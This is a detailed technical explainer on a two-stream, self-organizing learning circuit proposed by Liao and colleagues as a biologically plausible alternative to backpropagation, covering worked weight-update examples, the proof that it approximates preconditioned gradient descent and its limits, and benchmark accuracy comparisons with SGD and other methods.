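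### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The first rule had no gate G in the 2024 preprint. Suppose a hidden unit's sum is −0.2, so ReLU silences it, but it still receives a teaching signal of 0.12. If the unit below has an activity of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the 2024 rule adds 0.012 to the weight between them, while the 2026 rule leaves the weight unchanged, as backpropagation would. The gate therefore brings the rule closer to the gradient in this case, although the feedback pass is still linear. Liao and colleagues say the form of the postsynaptic signal is an open question and list both versions as possibilities.

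The preprint by Liao and colleagues also gives two different versions of the rule for changing V̄. Its equations, which match the 2026 rule, use the forward unit's activity after ReLU, but its pseudocode, the step-by-step outline of the program, uses the sum before ReLU. A silent unit with a sum of −0.2 would therefore leave V̄ unchanged under the equations but change it under the pseudocode.

The most general form of the 2024 circuit also let signals from the other stream influence whether a unit was active, and allowed other penalties in place of simple decay. The main experiments used neither option, and the 2026 equations leave both out.

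### One step in the chain of three units

This example applies the rules to the chain from the first section, with one feedback unit added beside the output unit and another beside the hidden unit. The chain's forward activities are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, its forward weights are 0.5 and 0.4, and its target is 1, so the output error is 0.8. The return weight W̄ between the feedback units starts at 0.3. At the hidden layer, V starts at 0.6 and V̄ at 0.5. All units are active, the learning rate is 0.1 for every weight, and there is no decay.

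The top feedback unit takes on the error, 0.8. The hidden feedback unit receives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. V̄ delivers 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 to the hidden forward unit as its teaching signal, and V delivers 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the hidden feedback unit. The weights then change as follows:

| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, input to hidden | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.12 × 1 = 0.012 | 0.512 |
| W, hidden to output | 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.44 |
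| W̄, top feedback to hidden feedback | 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.024 | 0.324 |
| V, hidden forward to hidden feedback | 0.6 | 0.1 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.012 | 0.612 |
| V̄, hidden feedback to hidden forward | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.012 | 0.512 |

The weight from hidden to output changes by 0.04, the same as under backpropagation, because the fixed connections at the top deliver its error directly. The weight from input to hidden changes in the right direction but grows by only 0.012, where backpropagation would add 0.032. The step is too small because the teaching signal reaches the hidden unit through W̄ and V̄, whose combined strength is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, when it should equal the forward weight, 0.4.

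W̄ changes by 0.024, which is 0.6 times the change to the forward weight it should match. Both changes contain the product of the output error and the hidden unit's activity, but V, which is 0.6, scales the version that reaches the feedback stream. The update can therefore make the return weight follow the forward weight without using the forward weight's value.

Over the next steps, the route for errors grows stronger. After ten steps, W̄ and V̄ together have a strength of about 0.36, and the forward weight has reached 0.77, so the hidden unit receives 46% of its correct error, up from 38% at the start. The output is then about 0.51, which backpropagation reaches in seven steps.

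In a harder case, the return weight W̄ starts with the wrong sign, at −0.3. The hidden feedback unit then carries −0.24, the teaching signal is −0.12, and the weight from input to hidden shrinks by 0.012. But the change to W̄ depends on V, the hidden activity and the error, which are all the same as before, so W̄ still grows by 0.024. It becomes positive on the 18th step, by which time the weight from input to hidden has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.42. That weight then starts to rise. The output increases throughout because the other forward weight keeps growing. Under feedback alignment, the forward weights had to change sign instead.

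This repair works because V and V̄ are both positive. It would also work if both were negative, because W̄ would become negative too and the two minus signs on the way to the hidden unit would cancel. If V and V̄ had opposite signs, W̄ would move in the wrong direction. The two cross-connections therefore have to agree, and the proof that the circuit approximates gradient descent depends on this agreement. Each step changes both by the same amount, 0.012 in the table, so only decay can close the gap between them.

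### Why the cross-connections leave activity alone

Liao and colleagues describe the four rules as almost completely symmetric. The one asymmetry is that signals through W and W̄ overwrite the activity of the units they reach, while signals through V and V̄ do not.

If V also drove activity, the hidden feedback unit in this chain would carry 0.24 + 0.3 = 0.54, a mixture of the error and the hidden unit's forward activity. Even with an output error of zero, it would still carry 0.3. V̄ would turn this into a teaching signal of 0.15, and the weight from input to hidden would grow by 0.015 even though the answer was already right. In the circuit as designed, apart from decay, all four changes are proportional to the error, so learning stops when the error is gone.

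The opposite case, in which V̄ drives the hidden forward unit, is less harmful. The unit's activity would rise from 0.5 to 0.62 during the feedback pass. The weight from hidden to output would then change by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.0496 instead of 0.04, because the rule would multiply the error by an activity that did not produce it. But the higher activity would also raise the output from 0.2 to 0.248, which is closer to the target. In the 2024 preprint, Liao and colleagues suggested that a brain could use this effect. After a complete cycle, the teaching signals could briefly adjust the forward activities and improve the response to the current image before any weight changed, so the same wiring would serve both immediate perception and long-term learning.

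The circuit needs some synapses that are used only for learning, which influence plasticity without changing how much the receiving neuron fires. Huh points out that no one has directly found synapses divided this way in the cortex, though dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive their inputs, can process teaching signals in separate compartments. The continuous-time model of Bacvanski and colleagues also makes this assumption, with errors entering each neuron through separate modulatory weights that control how its other weights change.

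### Streams of different widths

The two streams can have different numbers of units, because V and V̄ are full tables that can have any number of rows and columns. If a forward layer has 200 units and the feedback layer beside it has 1,000, V has 1,000 rows and 200 columns, and V̄ has 200 rows and 1,000 columns. The same rules apply, because each entry depends only on the two units it connects and the signals that reach them.

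Many feedback units can then jointly represent a forward unit's error, so no single one needs to hold the whole value. Suppose three feedback units have activities of 0.24, −0.1 and 0.3, and connect to a forward unit through V̄ weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The forward unit's teaching signal is 0.12 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.07.

A narrow feedback stream is more of a problem, because it can't deliver an independent error to every forward unit. With 50 feedback units beside 200 forward units, all 200 teaching signals are blends of the same 50 numbers. The proof therefore assumes that each feedback layer is at least as wide as the forward layer beside it. However, wider feedback layers need more connections. W̄ has a million weights between two feedback layers of 1,000 units, compared with 40,000 between two layers of 200.

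### Hebbian and heterosynaptic rules

The rule for W resembles the Hebbian rule behind the slogan in the McGovern Institute's announcement. Both multiply a presynaptic factor, from the sending side of the synapse, by a postsynaptic one, from the receiving side. In a Hebbian rule, the postsynaptic factor is the receiving neuron's own activity, which the synapse helped to produce, whereas in the MIT rule it is the teaching signal that arrives through V̄. The 2024 preprint calls the classical Hebbian rule homosynaptic because it uses only signals that pass through the synapse being changed. It calls its own rules heterosynaptic because they also use signals from other synapses on the same neuron.

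The two rules can move a weight in opposite directions. If the chain's target is 0 instead of 1 and the starting weights are the same, the output is still 0.2, so the error is −0.2. The hidden feedback unit carries 0.3 × −0.2 = −0.06, the teaching signal is −0.03, and the weight from input to hidden correctly shrinks by 0.003. A Hebbian rule would have strengthened this connection because the input and hidden units fired together.

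Liao and colleagues write that self-activation leads only to "non-informative arbitrary self-strengthening". A stronger weight makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the weight further. For a single weight w with an input of 1, the Hebbian change is ηw − γw. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and decay γ of 1%, the weight grows by 9% per step, from 0.5 to about 37 after 50 steps. With 20% decay, it shrinks by 10% per step toward zero. Ziyin and colleagues show that this kind of rule can settle only at zero or infinity, so modelers usually replace it with a version that limits the size of the weights, such as Oja's rule.

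The MIT rule avoids this direct loop because the teaching signal does not come through the weight it changes. With a steady teaching signal of 0.12, an input of 1 and 1% decay, the weight would settle at 0.1 × 0.12 / 0.01 = 1.2. Indirect loops remain because a stronger W raises activities that strengthen V̄, which in turn enlarges the teaching signal for W. The error normally shrinks as the network learns, which weakens these loops, but the rules alone do not guarantee stability.

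According to *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, certain Hebbian rules can extract the main patterns of variation in their inputs without a teacher, and models based on them reproduce orientation columns, the groups of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at the same angle. "Non-informative" is therefore too strong a description of Hebbian learning in general.

The slogan fits V and V̄ better. Their rules multiply the activities of the two units each synapse connects, so Huh classes them as effectively Hebbian, in contrast to the heterosynaptic rules for W and W̄. Liao and colleagues call all four heterosynaptic. Both descriptions are defensible because a V synapse uses its receiving neuron's activity, as a Hebbian synapse would, but that activity comes entirely from W̄ synapses. Since V does not drive the neuron, a stronger V does not make it more active,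 and the runaway loop of the Hebbian rule does not arise. V and V̄ can also weaken when the units at both ends are active, because feedback activity can be negative.

The MIT group uses "heterosynaptic" to describe where the factor that multiplies a synapse's own input comes from. *Natural-gradient learning for spiking neurons* uses the term differently. There, homosynaptic changes are proportional to a synapse's own input, while heterosynaptic changes also reach synapses that are receiving no input at the time. The MIT rules do not fit this second meaning because they all multiply by the synapse's own input, so a synapse without input changes only by decay.

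Two-signal rules may be hard to distinguish from Hebbian ones in recordings. When Ziyin and colleagues simulated networks with two-signal rules, the weight changes in most layers resembled Hebbian ones at first, then ran in the opposite direction, and later resembled Hebbian ones again. An experimenter who recorded only the two neurons at the ends of a W connection could therefore mistake its rule for a Hebbian one. Telling the rules apart would require changing the error while keeping both neurons' activity the same.

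## Why do these rules end up following the gradient?

None of the four rules contains a derivative, and no synapse has access to the strength of another. Any resemblance to gradient descent must therefore come from the way the weights change together. In the appendix to their February 2026 manuscript, Liao and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, each step changes the forward weights by

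ΔW = H × (gradient descent step) − γW + a small error,

where H = V̄V̄ᵀ. H is called a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales and mixes the components of the gradient before the weights change.

The manuscript's main text sketches a shorter derivation, in which the feedback activity is V̄ times the correct error and directly sets the weight change. As written, that would make H equal to V̄ alone, which has the wrong shape whenever the two streams differ in width. The appendix derives both factors of H, so the argument below follows the appendix but simplifies some steps.

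### The cross-connections align

Take one hidden layer with forward activity h and the feedback layer beside it with activity h̄. If V and V̄ learn at the same rate η, their rules are

ΔV = η h̄hᵀ − γV
ΔV̄ᵀ = η h̄hᵀ − γV̄ᵀ.

V and V̄ᵀ receive the same increment, so the Kolen-Pollack argument applies here too, and the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ at every step. Eventually, for example, the connection from forward unit 3 to feedback unit 7 is as strong as the one from feedback unit 7 to forward unit 3.

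Huh points out that the guarantee holds only when the learning rates match. The MIT group often used unequal rates, but this matters little here. If V learns at a quarter of the rate of V̄, with the same decay, it settles at a quarter of V̄ᵀ, and this constant factor cancels in the next stage of the argument. In a search over learning rates for a four-layer network, the best accuracy was 51.11% with both rates at 1.0 and 51.09% with rates that differed by a factor of 40.

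The speed of alignment is less certain. In the 2024 preprint's pseudocode, Liao and colleagues multiply the decay term by the learning rate as well. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.1%, the gap would then take 100,000 steps to fall to 37% of its original size. V and V̄ could still become similar sooner if their shared increments grew large enough. For example, if two weights start at 0.6 and −0.5 and each gain 1, they end at 1.6 and 0.5. The gap is still 1.1, but both weights are now positive.

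### The feedback stream takes the place of the transposed weights

Suppose V and V̄ have become steady, so that growth and decay cancel and γV = η h̄hᵀ at every layer. Suppose also, for now, that every forward unit is active, so ReLU changes nothing. Multiplying the lower layer's equation by Wᵀ turns h(lower)ᵀ into h(upper)ᵀ, because W is what carries activity from one layer to the next. On the other side, h̄(lower) is W̄h̄(upper). Together these give

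γV(lower)Wᵀ = η h̄(lower)h(upper)ᵀ = W̄ η h̄(upper)h(upper)ᵀ = γW̄V(upper),

and therefore

V(lower)Wᵀ = W̄V(upper).

The two sides of this equation describe routes from an upper forward layer to a lower feedback layer, and both give the same result. On the left, errors move down through Wᵀ, as in backpropagation, and then cross to the feedback stream, while on the right they cross first and then move down through W̄. So if the feedback stream starts with the correct errors at the top, every feedback layer below carries h̄ = Vδ, where δ is the list of errors that backpropagation would compute for the forward layer beside it. Liao and colleagues conclude that "the backward net has essentially become the transpose of the forward net."

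V̄ then delivers the teaching signal to the forward units:

V̄h̄ = V̄Vδ = V̄V̄ᵀδ = Hδ.

For example, suppose that in the chain of three units the forward weight to the output is 0.4, and V and V̄ are both 0.5 at the hidden layer. The cross-connection at the top is fixed at 1, so the equation gives W̄ = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. An output error of 0.8 becomes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the feedback unit and 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 at the hidden unit. The correct error is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so H is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25, the square of 0.5.

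Suppose each forward unit connects to one feedback unit, in any order, with strength 1, and V̄ reverses V. Then V̄V̄ᵀ is the identity matrix. If the feedback units are also gated like the forward units, the circuit performs ordinary gradient descent, even when the wires are crossed.

### Why a distorted gradient can still reduce the error

Suppose a layer has two forward units and V̄ is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5. H is then diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25. A gradient descent step of (1, 1) becomes (4, 0.25), so the first unit's weights change four times as much as under gradient descent and the second unit's change a quarter as much. The new direction is about 41° from the original but still points downhill.

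It would point downhill for any other gradient too. Whether a small step reduces the error depends on the overlap between the step taken and the gradient descent step. With δ for the correct errors, that overlap is

δᵀHδ = δᵀV̄V̄ᵀδ = |V̄ᵀδ|²,

a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. If H is positive definite, the overlap is positive whenever δ is not zero.

Whether the rules follow the gradient depends on the alignment of V and V̄. If V were diag(2, 0.5) and V̄ were diag(2, −0.5), their product would be diag(4, −0.25). Correct errors of (0.1, 1) would become (0.4, −0.25), and the overlap between the two would be 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21, so the step would increase the error.

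The guarantee also applies only to very small steps. Suppose the error is (a² + b²)/2 and a and b both start at 1, so the error starts at 1. With a learning rate of 0.6, plain gradient descent moves both to 0.4 and reduces the error to 0.16. With H = diag(4, 0.25) and the same learning rate, a moves to −1.4 and b to 0.85, and the error rises to 1.34. A large entry in H therefore requires a smaller learning rate.

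Weight decay also changes where the weights settle. In a footnote to the preprint, Liao and colleagues show that the full update is equivalent to preconditioned gradient descent with a penalty on large weights that is stronger where H is smaller. In the two-unit example, the penalty is 16 times as strong for weights into the second unit as for weights into the first. The circuit would have the same resting points as gradient descent without decay, but with decay it settles where the error gradient balances the penalty.

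### What "learning the learning algorithm" means

Preconditioners are common in machine learning. Adam, a widely used optimizer, gives every weight its own step size based on that weight's recent gradients, and natural gradient descent rescales the step according to how the weights affect the network's output. In both cases, a designer chose the preconditioner's formula. In the MIT circuit, H depends on V̄, which changes with experience, so the same error can produce a different weight change later in training. Liao and colleagues therefore write that the algorithm is "learning the learning algorithm itself".

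Ziyin and colleagues compare this to metaplasticity, the observation that a synapse's history affects how readily it changes. They simulated the effect in a single neuron learning a simple regression task. After only two examples, its synapse responded to new activity differently from an untrained synapse.

The four rules and their learning rates stay the same throughout training, and only H changes. It grows along directions in which forward activity and feedback activity have occurred together, and whether this helps depends on the task. Unlike many meta-learning methods, the circuit has no mechanism that measures how fast it is learning and adjusts H to make it learn faster.

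### Are the cross-connections steady?

The derivation depends most heavily on the cross-connections staying steady. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their result "relies on stationarity assumptions for inter-stream mappings" and leave the full dynamics, in which all four sets of weights change at once, to future work. The theorem in the *PNAS* article assumes that the pathways already line up closely enough. According to Huh, the rules guarantee that V and V̄ align, but not that the forward and feedback pathways align across layers, which the researchers observed when training was stable.

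The sketch in the manuscript's main text relies on V and V̄ changing slowly compared with W. In the experiments, however, V̄ usually learned four times as fast as W. The proof in the appendix requires only that V and V̄ settle, and a higher learning rate might even help them do so. The experiments therefore conflict more with the sketch than with the proof.

The group reports that changes in V̄ shrink toward zero during training, as evidence that V̄ settles. The theorem requires this, but it does not show that growth and decay are in balance. If the error signal disappeared, a cross-connection of strength 0.5 with a decay of 0.1% per step would change by only 0.0005 per step. It would look steady, although nothing was balancing the decay. The relevant comparison is between the change in V̄ and the decay term, γV̄. In the appendix, the group treats any small change as good enough, but the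 equation for W̄ requires dividing by γ, so a change of 0.0001 leaves a mismatch of 0.1 when γ is 0.001.

Direct measurements of the weight changes are more convincing. In the 100 randomly wired circuits that Ziyin and colleagues simulated, V̄ approached a steady state in every layer as the weight changes aligned with the gradient. Unlike the theory, these simulations also included momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and a cap on the size of updates.

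### One image or many?

The theorem applies to "any x" for which V and V̄ are steady, where x is a single input. Taken literally, this conflicts with the theorem's assumption that V has full rank, which ensures that different errors always produce different feedback patterns. If V is exactly steady for one image, then V = η h̄hᵀ/γ, a column of numbers times a row. Such a matrix has rank one, so it can output only one pattern, at varying strength. In a layer of 200 units, full rank means rank 200.

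The conflict remains even if V is slightly unsteady, because V approaches rank one as it gets closer to being steady for one image. If V responds equally strongly in 200 independent directions, for example, one image can account for only one of them, so at least 99.7% of the decay term has no matching growth.

A more natural reading is that V averages over many images and settles at η/γ times the average of h̄hᵀ. If one image activates forward unit 1 and feedback unit 1, and another activates forward unit 2 and feedback unit 2, the average has rank two even though each image contributes only a rank-one matrix.

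In a linear network, this is enough for most of the argument to hold. W and W̄ are the same for every image, so they can be taken outside the averages, and V(lower)Wᵀ = W̄V(upper) still holds between hidden layers. However, V still cannot reach full rank in a typical network. With ten output units and a linear feedback stream, all the activity in a feedback layer is a combination of ten patterns, so a fully settled V has a rank of at most ten, even with 200 units in the layer. The argument does not need a higher rank, because when h̄ = Vδ, the overlap with the gradient descent step is |h̄|², which is positive whenever any feedback arrives.

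The top of the network needs an extra condition because its cross-connections are fixed and do not follow the V̄ rule. The first set of return weights mixes the errors in the right proportions only if the average products of errors and outputs form a multiple of the identity matrix. This means every output must have the same average product with its own error, and an average product of zero with every other output's error.

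ReLU units cause a deeper problem because different images activate different units, so the correct return path varies from image to image. V is an average over all those cases and cannot match each one. The linear feedback pass also includes errors from inactive units.

Suppose a positive definite H gives each of two hidden units its own error plus 0.8 times the other's. The linear pass delivers errors of 0.1 for the first unit and −0.8 for the second, but the second was silent, so the correct errors are 0.1 and 0. The first unit receives 0.1 − 0.64 = −0.54, so it changes in the wrong direction. The gate in the 2026 rule stops the silent unit's incoming weights from learning, but H still passes that unit's error to its neighbor.

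The proof therefore does not show that an ordinary ReLU network follows the gradient when averaged over data. The network may still follow it well if silent units contribute little or if their contributions cancel across images, but whether either condition holds has to be measured.

### Width, rank and depth

The theorem requires each feedback layer to be at least as wide as the forward layer beside it. If a feedback layer is narrower, H cannot have full rank. H would still never reverse the gradient, but errors in some directions would produce no learning, so training could stop while some of the error could still be corrected.

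H can become narrow in practice even when the feedback layer is wide. Liao and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden layers of 60 units on photographs of house numbers. At the start, V̄V̄ᵀ was close to diagonal. After 50 passes through the data, units in the same layer had become correlated and the matrix was effectively low-rank, with a few directions accounting for most of its strength. The ten-output limit may be part of the reason, but gradient descent also tends to produce low-rank weights.

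Huh notes that this compression could favor simple solutions but also suppress learning about features outside the dominant directions. A matrix such as diag(4, 0.0001) is positive definite and satisfies the theorem, yet it slows learning in the second direction by a factor of 10,000. Weight decay could then erase changes in that direction faster than learning makes them.

In the appendix, the mismatch grows in proportion to the number of layers the signal passes through, although the theorem's statement shows only one small error term. If each layer added 2% of the signal's size and the return weights did not enlarge earlier mismatches, eight layers would add 16%. If each layer also enlarged earlier mismatches by half relative to the signal, the total after eight layers would be about 99% of the signal's size. Deeper versions of the circuit can lose alignment and diverge, which Huh attributes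 to accumulated routing errors.

### A theory without the full-rank assumption

The broader theory of Ziyin and colleagues reaches a similar formula with fewer conditions. It requires V̄ to be steady for an input but does not require full rank or a wide feedback layer. Starting from γV̄ = η hh̄ᵀ and multiplying on the left by δᵀ gives

γδᵀV̄ = η(δ·h)h̄ᵀ,

where δ·h is the sum of each unit's error times its activity. Provided that sum is not zero, h̄ is V̄ᵀδ multiplied by the number γ/(η δ·h). The teaching signal is therefore Hδ multiplied by the same number. The result follows the gradient if δ·h is positive and goes against it if δ·h is negative.

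For a deep network to learn, the sign must agree across layers. Ziyin and colleagues call this dynamical consistency and show that ReLU networks without bias terms have it automatically. In the chain, the output is 0.2 and its error is 0.8, so their product is 0.16. The hidden unit has an activity of 0.5 and an error of 0.32, which also multiply to 0.16. Passing the error down once more gives the input an error of 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, and since the input's activity is 1, the product is again 0.16.

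The shared sign also has to be positive, which isn't guaranteed. If the output were 1.2 and the target 1, the error would be −0.2 and the product of output and error would be −0.24. According to the theory, weight decay tends to prevent this by holding outputs below their targets. When the last layer's weights are steady, the product equals a positive constant times the sum of the squared weights in that layer.

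Simulations suggest that consistency matters. When Ziyin and colleagues varied which layers of the two streams were connected, ReLU networks performed similarly under most arrangements. Accuracy ranged from 10% (chance) to about 40% in networks whose units output only a sign, which do not guarantee consistency. In other networks without the guarantee, layers began with conflicting signs that came to match during training, and the researchers say they do not yet understand why.

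This theory doesn't need the full-rank assumption, but the difficulty with a single image remains. If V̄ is exactly steady for one image, it equals η hh̄ᵀ/γ, and the teaching signal V̄h̄ is a positive multiple of h. The signal then pushes every active unit to become more active, whatever that unit's own error. Ziyin and colleagues use the same calculation to explain why their rule can look Hebbian. Suppose two hidden units have activities of 0.5 and 0.3 and correct errors of 0.32 and −0.24. The sum δ·h is 0.16 − 0.072 = 0.088, so the condition holds, and the teaching signal is 68° from the correct errors. It still reduces the error, but it strengthens the second unit when that unit should weaken. The result therefore holds under exact steadiness, but it doesn't ensure that each unit changes in the right direction.

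The researchers note that V̄ need not be steady overall, as long as its change is small for some inputs and the effects of the others cancel like noise. This is plausible, and they say their simulations point that way, but they do not prove that the cancellation occurs. They also say it is unknown whether steadiness is necessary at all, and that pilot simulations suggest it sometimes is not.

One experiment shows that the circuit can do more than reproduce the exact gradient. The researchers replaced ReLU with a staircase version whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation could train only the last layer. The MIT circuit trained the whole network and came close to its best performance with about four steps per unit of input. Its weight changes lined up with the gradient of the corresponding smooth ReLU network. This fits the theory that the useful signal comes from correlations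 between activities rather than from a calculated slope.

### How much error can learning tolerate?

Learning can succeed without following a gradient exactly. *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) studies networks in which some neurons' outgoing synapses change in the opposite direction from gradient descent. When a network contains both these reversed neurons and ordinary ones, the combined changes are not the gradient of any error function. In a linear network with one hidden layer, a small share of reversed neurons left the correct solutions stable, but a large share could make learning chaotic and destroy performance. Reversals sometimes sped up learning by moving the weights away from a point where gradient descent would have stalled.

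The tolerance depended on the network's shape and on where the reversals were. At most half of the neurons feeding the output could have reversed rules before the solutions became unstable. For neurons feeding the hidden layer, the solutions became unstable once the number of inputs exceeded about 0.3 times the number of hidden units, almost regardless of how many neurons were reversed. This threshold does not carry over directly to the MIT network for CIFAR-10, because that network's leftover errors come from imperfect routing, not from neurons with permanently reversed rules. If it did, the network would be well into the unstable range, since it has 3,072 inputs and 200 units in its first hidden layer, a ratio of about 15.

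## How well did it learn, and which connections mattered?

The proof covers only idealized conditions, so most of the evidence that a whole network can learn this way comes from experiments. Liao and colleagues trained the circuit on seven collections of labeled images and compared its accuracy with that of four other methods. They also froze some of the connections, varied the width of the feedback stream, and measured how closely the weight changes followed the gradient.

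### Accuracy on seven image collections

The networks were small and fully connected, so every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. In the 2024 preprint by Liao and colleagues, the standard version has three hidden layers of 200 units, with feedback layers of the same width beside them. The four baselines were gradient descent with ordinary backpropagation (SGD); feedback alignment, which keeps its return weights random; and weight mirroring and the Kolen-Pollack method, which both learn their return weights.

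The researchers ran each experiment five times. The *PNAS* article gives these average accuracies, in percent, with error bars:

| Images | SAM | SGD | Weight mirroring | Kolen-Pollack | Feedback alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 51.91 ± 0.21 | 50.36 ± 0.16 | 49.35 ± 0.13 | 48.16 ± 0.09 | 47.85 ± 0.20 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.85 ± 0.10 | 98.44 ± 0.09 | 98.40 ± 0.23 | 98.45 ± 0.09 | 97.80 ± 0.19 |
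| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.86 ± 0.17 | 88.63 ± 0.26 | 88.34 ± 0.36 | 88.52 ± 0.25 | 85.41 ± 0.26 |
| ChestMNIST (chest X-rays) | 73.21 ± 0.11 | 73.26 ± 0.14 | 70.14 ± 0.08 | 71.03 ± 0.10 | 70.44 ± 0.27 |
| PathMNIST (colorectal tissue) | 70.23 ± 0.15 | 70.11 ± 0.10 | 70.00 ± 0.15 | 69.51 ± 0.05 | 69.90 ± 0.10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 78.50 ± 0.07 | 78.20 ± 0.13 | 78.08 ± 0.15 | 78.20 ± 0.05 | 78.03 ± 0.15 |
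| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 41.50 ± 0.10 | 41.00 ± 0.07 | 39.48 ± 0.19 | 40.32 ± 0.11 | 39.29 ± 0.23 |

SAM had the highest average on six of the seven collections. On ChestMNIST it finished 0.05 percentage points behind SGD. (Both drafts put this deficit at 0.02 points in the text, although their tables already implied 0.05. The published text has the right number.)

The gap between SAM and SGD is no larger than the error bars on Fashion-MNIST, ChestMNIST and PathMNIST, so those results are best read as ties. The largest lead is 1.55 points on CIFAR-10, or about 155 more correct answers on 10,000 test images.

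All five methods finished within half a point of one another on SVHN and within three quarters of a point on PathMNIST. A task on which fixed random return weights do about as well as the true gradient is a poor test of how accurately a circuit assigns credit. CIFAR-10, ChestMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and STL-10 are more informative. In ChestMNIST, each X-ray can carry several of 14 disease labels, so researchers can count accuracy in more than one way, and the article does not specify which one the group used.

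Liao and colleagues write that SGD and SAM significantly outperform the other biologically motivated methods. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, but the Kolen-Pollack method equaled SGD on MNIST and SVHN and came within the error bars on Fashion-MNIST.

### What "a similar level" means

According to the McGovern Institute, the self-organizing network "performed at a similar level" to networks that learn by backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of network were right about half the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the best image classifiers are right more than 99% of the time.

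The low scores come mostly from the type of network. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors, so it would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, have a large advantage. In their 2015 study of sign symmetry, Liao, Leibo and Poggio reached about 77% on CIFAR-10 using convolutional networks trained with ordinary gradient descent.

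Using the same simple network for every method is still a reasonable way to compare learning rules, since it keeps the architecture from affecting the ranking. But hidden layers add little to this kind of network. A linear model, which has no useful hidden layers, scores about 40% on CIFAR-10 in the group's own tests. SGD reaches 50.36%, so good credit assignment adds about ten points. Feedback alignment gains almost eight of those ten with fixed return weights. A rough approximation to the gradient is therefore enough to come close to SGD here, and the result doesn't show how the circuit would do on a task that needs a more accurate approximation.

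A circuit that approximates gradient descent could still beat it on new images, because accuracy there depends on more than the quality of the gradient. A network with almost 700,000 weights can memorize many of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and a method that fits them less tightly sometimes does better on the test images. SAM's weight decay and preconditioner could both have this effect. The comparison doesn't include accuracy on the training images, which would help show whether SAM learned the task better or just overfitted less.

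### Were the baselines tuned as carefully?

Liao and colleagues tried 64 combinations of SAM's four learning rates and used the best. They found it helpful to keep the ratios between the rates fixed and adjust only their overall size for each task.

Poorly chosen rates could easily lower the circuit's accuracy by several points. In the preprint, Liao and colleagues report results from a search on a four-layer network, apparently on CIFAR-10. The printed grids contain 144 combinations, not 64, and accuracy ranges from 12.31%, barely better than guessing, to 51.25%. Only 12 combinations beat the 50.36% that SGD achieved in the main comparison. Nearly half, 66, did no better than feedback alignment's 47.85%, and 14 fell below 40%, about the level of a linear model. These comparisons are approximate because the search used a shallower network than the main experiments.

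The worst results came from combining a low learning rate for one of the two within-stream sets of weights, W and W̄, with a high rate for the other. The best came from setting both rates to the highest values tested, which suggests that a wider search might have found something better. In the best combination, V̄'s learning rate was no higher than W's, which doesn't quite match the group's remark that V̄ usually needs four times the learning rate of W.

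The article contains no comparable account of tuning for the baselines. It describes each method in a sentence and doesn't mention learning rates or a search, so readers can't tell whether the group tuned them as thoroughly. SGD needs only one learning rate, so even ten or twenty trials would cover it well. If the researchers used a default value instead, a better one could shrink SAM's lead on CIFAR-10 or reverse it. The same applies to the three biologically motivated baselines, which trail SAM by 2.5 to 4.1 points on CIFAR-10.

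The researchers divide each collection into training and test images and don't describe a third set for choosing settings. If they picked the winning combination of rates by test accuracy, SAM's scores would be slightly too high. Averaging five runs evens out variation from the random starting weights, but it would not correct for a combination that happens to suit those test images. With 64 candidate combinations, this bias is probably small next to a 1.55-point lead, but it could matter for leads of a few tenths of a point, such as those on SVHN and MNIST.

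The group has released its code, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with an equal search for every method. Until someone does, the results are much stronger evidence that SAM is about as accurate as SGD on small networks than that it is more accurate.

### The corrected Fashion-MNIST scores

The Fashion-MNIST results in both drafts were implausibly high. The February 2026 manuscript by Liao and colleagues still gave 97.23% for SAM, 96.80% for SGD and about 96% for the other three methods. Fully connected networks of this size normally score in the high 80s on Fashion-MNIST, and the best results from much more powerful convolutional networks are close to 97%.

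The published scores, 88.86% for SAM and 88.63% for SGD, are in the normal range. Scores for all five methods are about 7.6 to 10.3 points lower than in the 2024 preprint, while the table's other six columns are identical to the second decimal. The article does not mention the earlier figures or explain the change. The drafts may have reported accuracy on the training images, for which 97% would be unremarkable.

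The correction makes SAM's advantage over SGD less certain. In the drafts, SAM led by 0.43 points with error bars of less than 0.1. It now leads by 0.23 points, with error bars about as large as the lead. SAM's margin over the Kolen-Pollack method fell from 1.10 points to 0.34. But feedback alignment is now more clearly separated from the other methods, trailing SGD by more than three points instead of one.

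### Freezing the connections

Liao and colleagues ran ablations on CIFAR-10 to find out which connections matter. They gave all four sets of weights random starting values but let only some sets change, always including W.

| Plastic connections | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| W only | 40%, the same as a linear model |
| W and V̄ | 46% |
| W, W̄ and V | similar to W and V̄ |
| All four | the level of SGD, about 50% |

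When only W was plastic, the hidden layers added no measurable improvement over a linear model, although the last layer could still learn from the exact error. Letting V̄ change as well made a bigger difference than any other single addition.

The learning rules help explain why. V̄ is the last link before the forward units, so it can partly compensate for a frozen W̄. In the chain of three units with W̄ frozen at −0.3, the hidden feedback unit carries −0.24, so the first step changes V̄ by 0.1 × 0.5 × (−0.24) = −0.012. This moves V̄ toward a negative value, which would cancel the minus sign in W̄.

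A plastic W̄ compensates less reliably for cross-connections frozen at random values, because V and V̄ then have no chance to come into agreement.

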